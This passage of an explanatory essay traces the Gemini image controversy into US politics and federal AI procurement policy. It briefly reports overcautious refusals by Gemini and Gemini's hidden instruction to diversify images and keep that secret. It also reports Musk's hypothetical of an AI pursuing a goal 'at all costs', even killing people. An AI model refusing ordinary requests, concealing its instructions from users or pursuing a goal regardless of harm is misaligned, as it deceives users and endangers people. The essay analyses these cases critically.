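Solana's account of the team also differs from Google's public explanation. Prabhakar Raghavan denied in a post that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, so the company did not present the images of Nazis as the only problem.

The two harms are compatible, and Solana himself traced the non-white Nazis to the removal of white people. The argument was about which harm mattered more. There don't appear to be any studies of how often the press emphasized each harm, or polls on which explanation the public believed. The 2025 survey by Sean Westwood and his colleagues asked Americans about the slant of chatbots' written answers, not about Gemini's images.

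### What "safety" meant

Solana described Gemini's "safety" architecture as including the model that added diversity to prompts, along with the checks for self-harm and pictures of children. People who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone also call their field AI safety. Someone who knew the word only from Gemini could reasonably conclude that safety meant political correctness.

Mowshowitz feared that if people came to see limits on AI as "woke", opponents would use that as a reason to reject all limits, including those on deepfakes and on systems that might threaten human survival. He wrote that "the 'ethicists' could bring us all down with them". At the time he had seen only one person make this mistake. But he thought AI policy had been lucky to avoid a partisan split, and that a split became more likely the longer people talked about Gemini.

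He partly blamed accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and accused them of confusing the two meanings in bad faith. He admitted that the confusion was older than their movement and that companies had ordinary reasons for it. A company may well find it convenient to have one department, with one name, handle everything its product should not do.

One response was to give up the term "AI safety". A reader replying to Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, as saying that he had given up on the term and had never really endorsed it. Yudkowsky thought "AI alignment" was the name worth saving, but complained that companies had begun to use that too, for "systems that scold users". His half-joking alternative was "AI notkilleveryoneism". The reader preferred "AI existential safety".

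A new name would help specialists understand each other but would do little to address Mowshowitz's fear. Voters and politicians would still learn about limits on AI mostly from the products they used, and "alignment" had already started to take on the same associations.

Another reader thought the scandal might suit Google. On this view, the press would complain about Gemini whatever it did, and complaints about dangerous advice would lead to calls for regulation. Complaints about "wokeness" would fade once Google fixed the problem, and Google could later cite them against laws requiring AI companies to censor their models. The reader also thought no serious policymaker would act on such complaints, which the executive order showed was wrong. But the order regulated only the government's own purchases, so the reader's guess about wider regulation held up better.

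### Musk's combined argument

Yishan Wong had asked people to set diversity aside and look at the problem of control. Elon Musk combined the two issues in March 2024. Geo.tv's *Elon Musk makes big revelation about Google's AI Gemini* (2024) reported on 16 March that Musk had posted on X to explain the danger of "woke AI, especially forced diversity", after a friend suggested he clarify it. Benzinga quoted his central claim, that Google had programmed Gemini to pursue diversity "at all costs" and that an AI with such a goal "will do whatever it can to cause that outcome, potentially even killing people".

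The argument starts with the political-bias reading, in which developers give an AI a political goal. It then adds an older worry about AI safety, that a powerful system might pursue one goal and sacrifice everything its makers forgot to mention. For example, an AI told to make a team of engineers more diverse, whatever the consequences, could recruit new engineers or get rid of some of the existing ones.

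Gemini is a poor example of such a system. It had no overriding goal and applied its diversity instruction unevenly. It also refused many requests, which did nothing to increase diversity. Through the image feature, it could only return text and pictures.

Musk's argument also depends mostly on the words "at all costs." An AI that pursued profit or historical accuracy at all costs could be just as dangerous, so the argument supports caution about powerful AI in general and gives no special reason to fear diversity. Musk had a commercial interest in the narrower conclusion because his company sells a competing chatbot, Grok. Douthat's version, in which either foolish or ideological developers could misuse a very powerful AI, is easier to defend because it doesn't require Gemini to have pursued one goal at all costs.

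### Republican inquiries to Google

On 3 June 2024, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J. D. Vance, sent Pichai a fairly restrained letter about Gemini (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2024). They praised Google's research, thanked the company for acting quickly on the images, and wrote that some of Gemini's outputs "appear to misrepresent objective facts". They were less satisfied with Google's response to Gemini's written answers, such as the comparison of Musk with Hitler, because the company had made no public statement about those answers.

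The senators asked whether Google had known of the faults before the launch, and why it had either gone ahead anyway or missed them. They also asked which decisions had led to the "diverse" Founding Fathers, whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints in training, and how its silence about the written answers fitted its stated commitment to AI ethics. The remaining questions covered topics such as users' privacy and a data deal with Reddit.

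Some of these questions did not assume political bias. Wong could have asked why Google had missed the faults, and Margaret Mitchell could have asked about its commitment to ethics. Full answers would have settled much of the dispute over what Google knew.

The accompanying press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), was much less cautious than the letter. In it, Lummis's office wrote that Gemini's outputs "intentionally disregard" historical facts "to align with woke ideology", stating as fact what the senators were asking Google to explain. The office also claimed that Gemini "exclusively" produced diverse images of historical figures, although The Verge had got group portraits of almost exclusively white Founding Fathers. Lummis said she feared that Google was developing Gemini to "tilt the political scales and rewrite history".

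At the state level, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, alleged that Gemini "deliberately" gave inaccurate information. A letter about Google's AI, posted on the Montana Department of Justice website, cites reports by CNN, the New York Post and Fox Business. The senators also relied mainly on press reports and users' posts, although they had Pichai's leaked memo as well. Such sources are good evidence of what Gemini produced, but they offer only weak support for claims about why it did so.

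### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance, vice president since January 2025, addressed the international AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript of *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had advanced "downright ahistorical social agendas through AI". His examples were image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and that America's doughboys, its First World War infantry, were women.

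He did not name Google, but he had signed the letter to Pichai eight months earlier, so he knew about Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers. This is better evidence of a connection than the order of events alone. The letter didn't mention doughboys, and that example may have come from another product.

Vance said people were right to laugh at the pictures but should remember the lesson. He promised the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free from ideological bias and never restricted citizens' right to free speech. These promises could conflict, because a government that checked every American chatbot for ideology would be supervising speech. A company might reasonably object that its chatbot's opinions were its own business.

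The speech also gives some support to Mowshowitz's fear. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and later said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He brought up the pictures immediately after warning that large companies might ask for safety regulations to protect themselves from competitors, so he criticised safety rules and "social agendas" in the same part of the speech.

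However, he gave other reasons for opposing safety rules, saying they would favour established companies and slow a promising industry. He could have made both arguments without the Gemini images. The speech shows that a leading politician discussed both subjects together, but it doesn't show that the images turned him against regulation.

### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that people could build into AI (Trump, 2025). As his first example, he wrote that "one major AI model" had drawn popes, Vikings and America's founders with the wrong race or sex.

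Trump did not name Google, but the description clearly fits Gemini. His next example was "another AI model" that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Fox Business had reported the same behaviour from Gemini, so he may have counted one product twice. In his last example, an AI model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This resembles Musk's argument, since in both cases an AI puts a social value above human lives. However, a chatbot's answer to an absurd hypothetical is weak evidence of what it would do.

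The order, Vance's speech and the senators' letter all omit the pictures of German soldiers. The politicians may have preferred examples that Americans would recognise. The pictures also fitted their argument badly, because they make little sense as propaganda.

The order tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
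- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only federal purchases. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", so the order does not restrict which chatbots Google can offer the public. If a company selling to an agency breaks the order's terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, it can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

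These rules apply less clearly to the 2024 pictures than the order's introduction suggests. The order defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which leaves out an image generator such as Imagen 2. The definition would have covered Gemini's chat model and a language model that rewrote prompts. But "draw a pope" is not obviously a request for factual information, so Google could have argued that the truth-seeking principle didn't apply.

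The neutrality principle would have applied most clearly to the hidden instruction. Google had told Gemini to vary people's ethnicities and, according to the text that users extracted, to keep this secret. Google would have had a better defence if it had shown users the instruction, since the principle exempts judgements that users can readily see. The refusals would have been harder to judge, because the principle bars developers only from "intentionally" building in ideological judgements, and nobody outside Google knows whether it intended the refusals.

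### The order's account of the cause

Trump wrote that the model had changed historical figures because "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is partly right, because a diversity measure caused the inaccurate pictures, and in Wan and colleagues' experiment, adding a diversity prompt made DALL-E 3 less accurate. The word "trained" fits Solana's account of a fine-tuned model that rewrote prompts, but not the short written instruction that users extracted.

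The word "prioritize" has less support. It implies that someone at Google weighed diversity against accuracy and chose diversity, but no document or witness has shown that anyone made that choice about historical scenes.

The order also doesn't mention why companies added such measures. Image generators can also misrepresent people by default, for example by drawing nearly all chief executives as white men. Trump's definition of DEI in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which would cover an instruction to vary the race and sex of doctors as well as one that changed how popes looked. It would not cover the default bias the instruction was meant to correct, because nobody added that bias deliberately. The order therefore conflicts with the ethics reading, whose supporters wanted accurate images of popes and varied images of doctors.

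Trump cited the pictures as part of the official justification for the policy. But his administration had been ending DEI programmes across the government since January 2025, and it might have extended that campaign to AI even without the Gemini incident.

### From principles to contracts

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. Its director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. It repeated both principles almost word for word but dropped "such as DEI" from the second, so the rule as worded applies equally to conservative and progressive dogmas.

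The guidance requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (known as a card), materials that help people use it properly, and a way for users to report biased outputs. It doesn't set a test that a model must pass. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, therefore describes the policy as a set of transparency requirements.

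An agency can ask for more if needed, especially for a chatbot that the public will use. It may request the model's system prompt, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests, including paired-prompt tests on political topics. The 2024 comparison of Black and white couples was a test of this kind. Vendors may also have to disclose changes they made to satisfy other governments. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, took these governments to include US states as well as foreign countries.

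Agencies must follow the guidance for image generators only "where practicable", so the rules are looser for the type of product that gave Trump his first example than they are for chatbots. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

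In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, turned the principles into contract language, publishing a draft in March and a heavily revised version in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explained that the June clause applied whenever a language model would process government data. Its obligations extended through the supply chain, so they could bind the company that built a model even if another firm held the contract.

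Most of the clause concerned data protection, and one part was a framework for the two principles. The June version also softened the penalties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that it capped what a vendor would owe for removing its model and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

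*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major problems with parts of the clause, including the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA made some changes in response to public comments and issued the clause around the start of October. It used a "deviation", which lets agencies use new terms before the formal rulemaking is finished (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

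The Pentagon followed later that month, when its head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on the two principles, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Arguments about the order

The best defence of the order is that the government is acting as a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits can reasonably insist that it be accurate and not favour a party. Vendors have several ways to comply, and the order tells OMB to avoid, where practicable, forcing them to reveal sensitive technical data. Ben Thompson wanted companies to be free to give their models any viewpoint, and the order formally leaves them that freedom because it covers only federal purchases. It could still affect the chatbots the public uses if companies found it too expensive to maintain a separate version for the government.

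In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (March 2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, called the principles "great principles to aim for" but doubted that the guidance would achieve them. She objected that vendors largely evaluate themselves, choose how much detail to put in their documents, and receive the complaints about their own products. The last objection is a little too strong, because the guidance also tells agencies to create ways for their staff to report violations, though it doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.

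She also argued that language models have no way to determine what is factual. Wan and colleagues found that looking facts up helps, but many mistakes remain. A contract that demanded perfect historical accuracy would therefore exclude every vendor.

Hickok's strongest evidence of uneven enforcement was Grok. Her group and others had warned OMB that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. Yet the administration kept expanding its use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that selling the government an untruthful model carried "pretty harsh" consequences, but Hickok replied that nobody had yet imposed them.

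Enforcement is slower for existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms to those contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Grok's 18-month federal contract began in September 2025, so it could run on its old terms until about March 2027, when the guidance would have only nine months left.

Neutrality is also difficult to define. An agency that required a chatbot to give both sides of every political question would have to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Most leading chatbots leaned left in researchers' tests, so a strict numerical limit on political lean could have ruled out several of the government's main suppliers. OMB avoided this problem by asking for documents instead of scores, but that makes it harder to tell when a vendor has broken the rules.

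### Traces of the ethics and safety readings

The order's title and examples come from the political-bias reading, but the guidance relies partly on tools that critics of that reading developed. Mitchell and Timnit Gebru were among the researchers who proposed model cards in 2019 to record what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Agencies must now request these cards under a policy against "woke AI", which shows that the ethicists' methods could outlast political hostility to their aims. The use of model cards is not a result of the Gemini affair, since they were common in the industry well before it.

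The request for system prompts also resembles part of a proposal that Mowshowitz made, half-jokingly, in February 2024. He suggested that large companies should have to publish their custom instructions, prompt engineering and filters, and that in exchange developers would agree not to release the most powerful models for anyone to download. The guidance is more limited than the first part of his proposal, because an agency can ask to see these things but the vendor need not publish them. Nothing suggests that OMB got the idea from him, and critics of all three kinds had reason to dislike hidden instructions.

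The government has also taken up very powerful AI systems, the subject that mattered most to Mowshowitz. In September 2026 the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Hostility to "woke AI" had therefore not kept the administration from addressing these systems, though it remained wary of binding rules. The order has no evident link to Gemini's pictures.

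Google added testers and ran longer checks before it let Gemini draw people again. Supporters of the ethics and safety readings can cite these changes as signs of influence on the company, since both groups had called for better testing. But the senators had also called for it, and Google did not say whose criticism it was answering.
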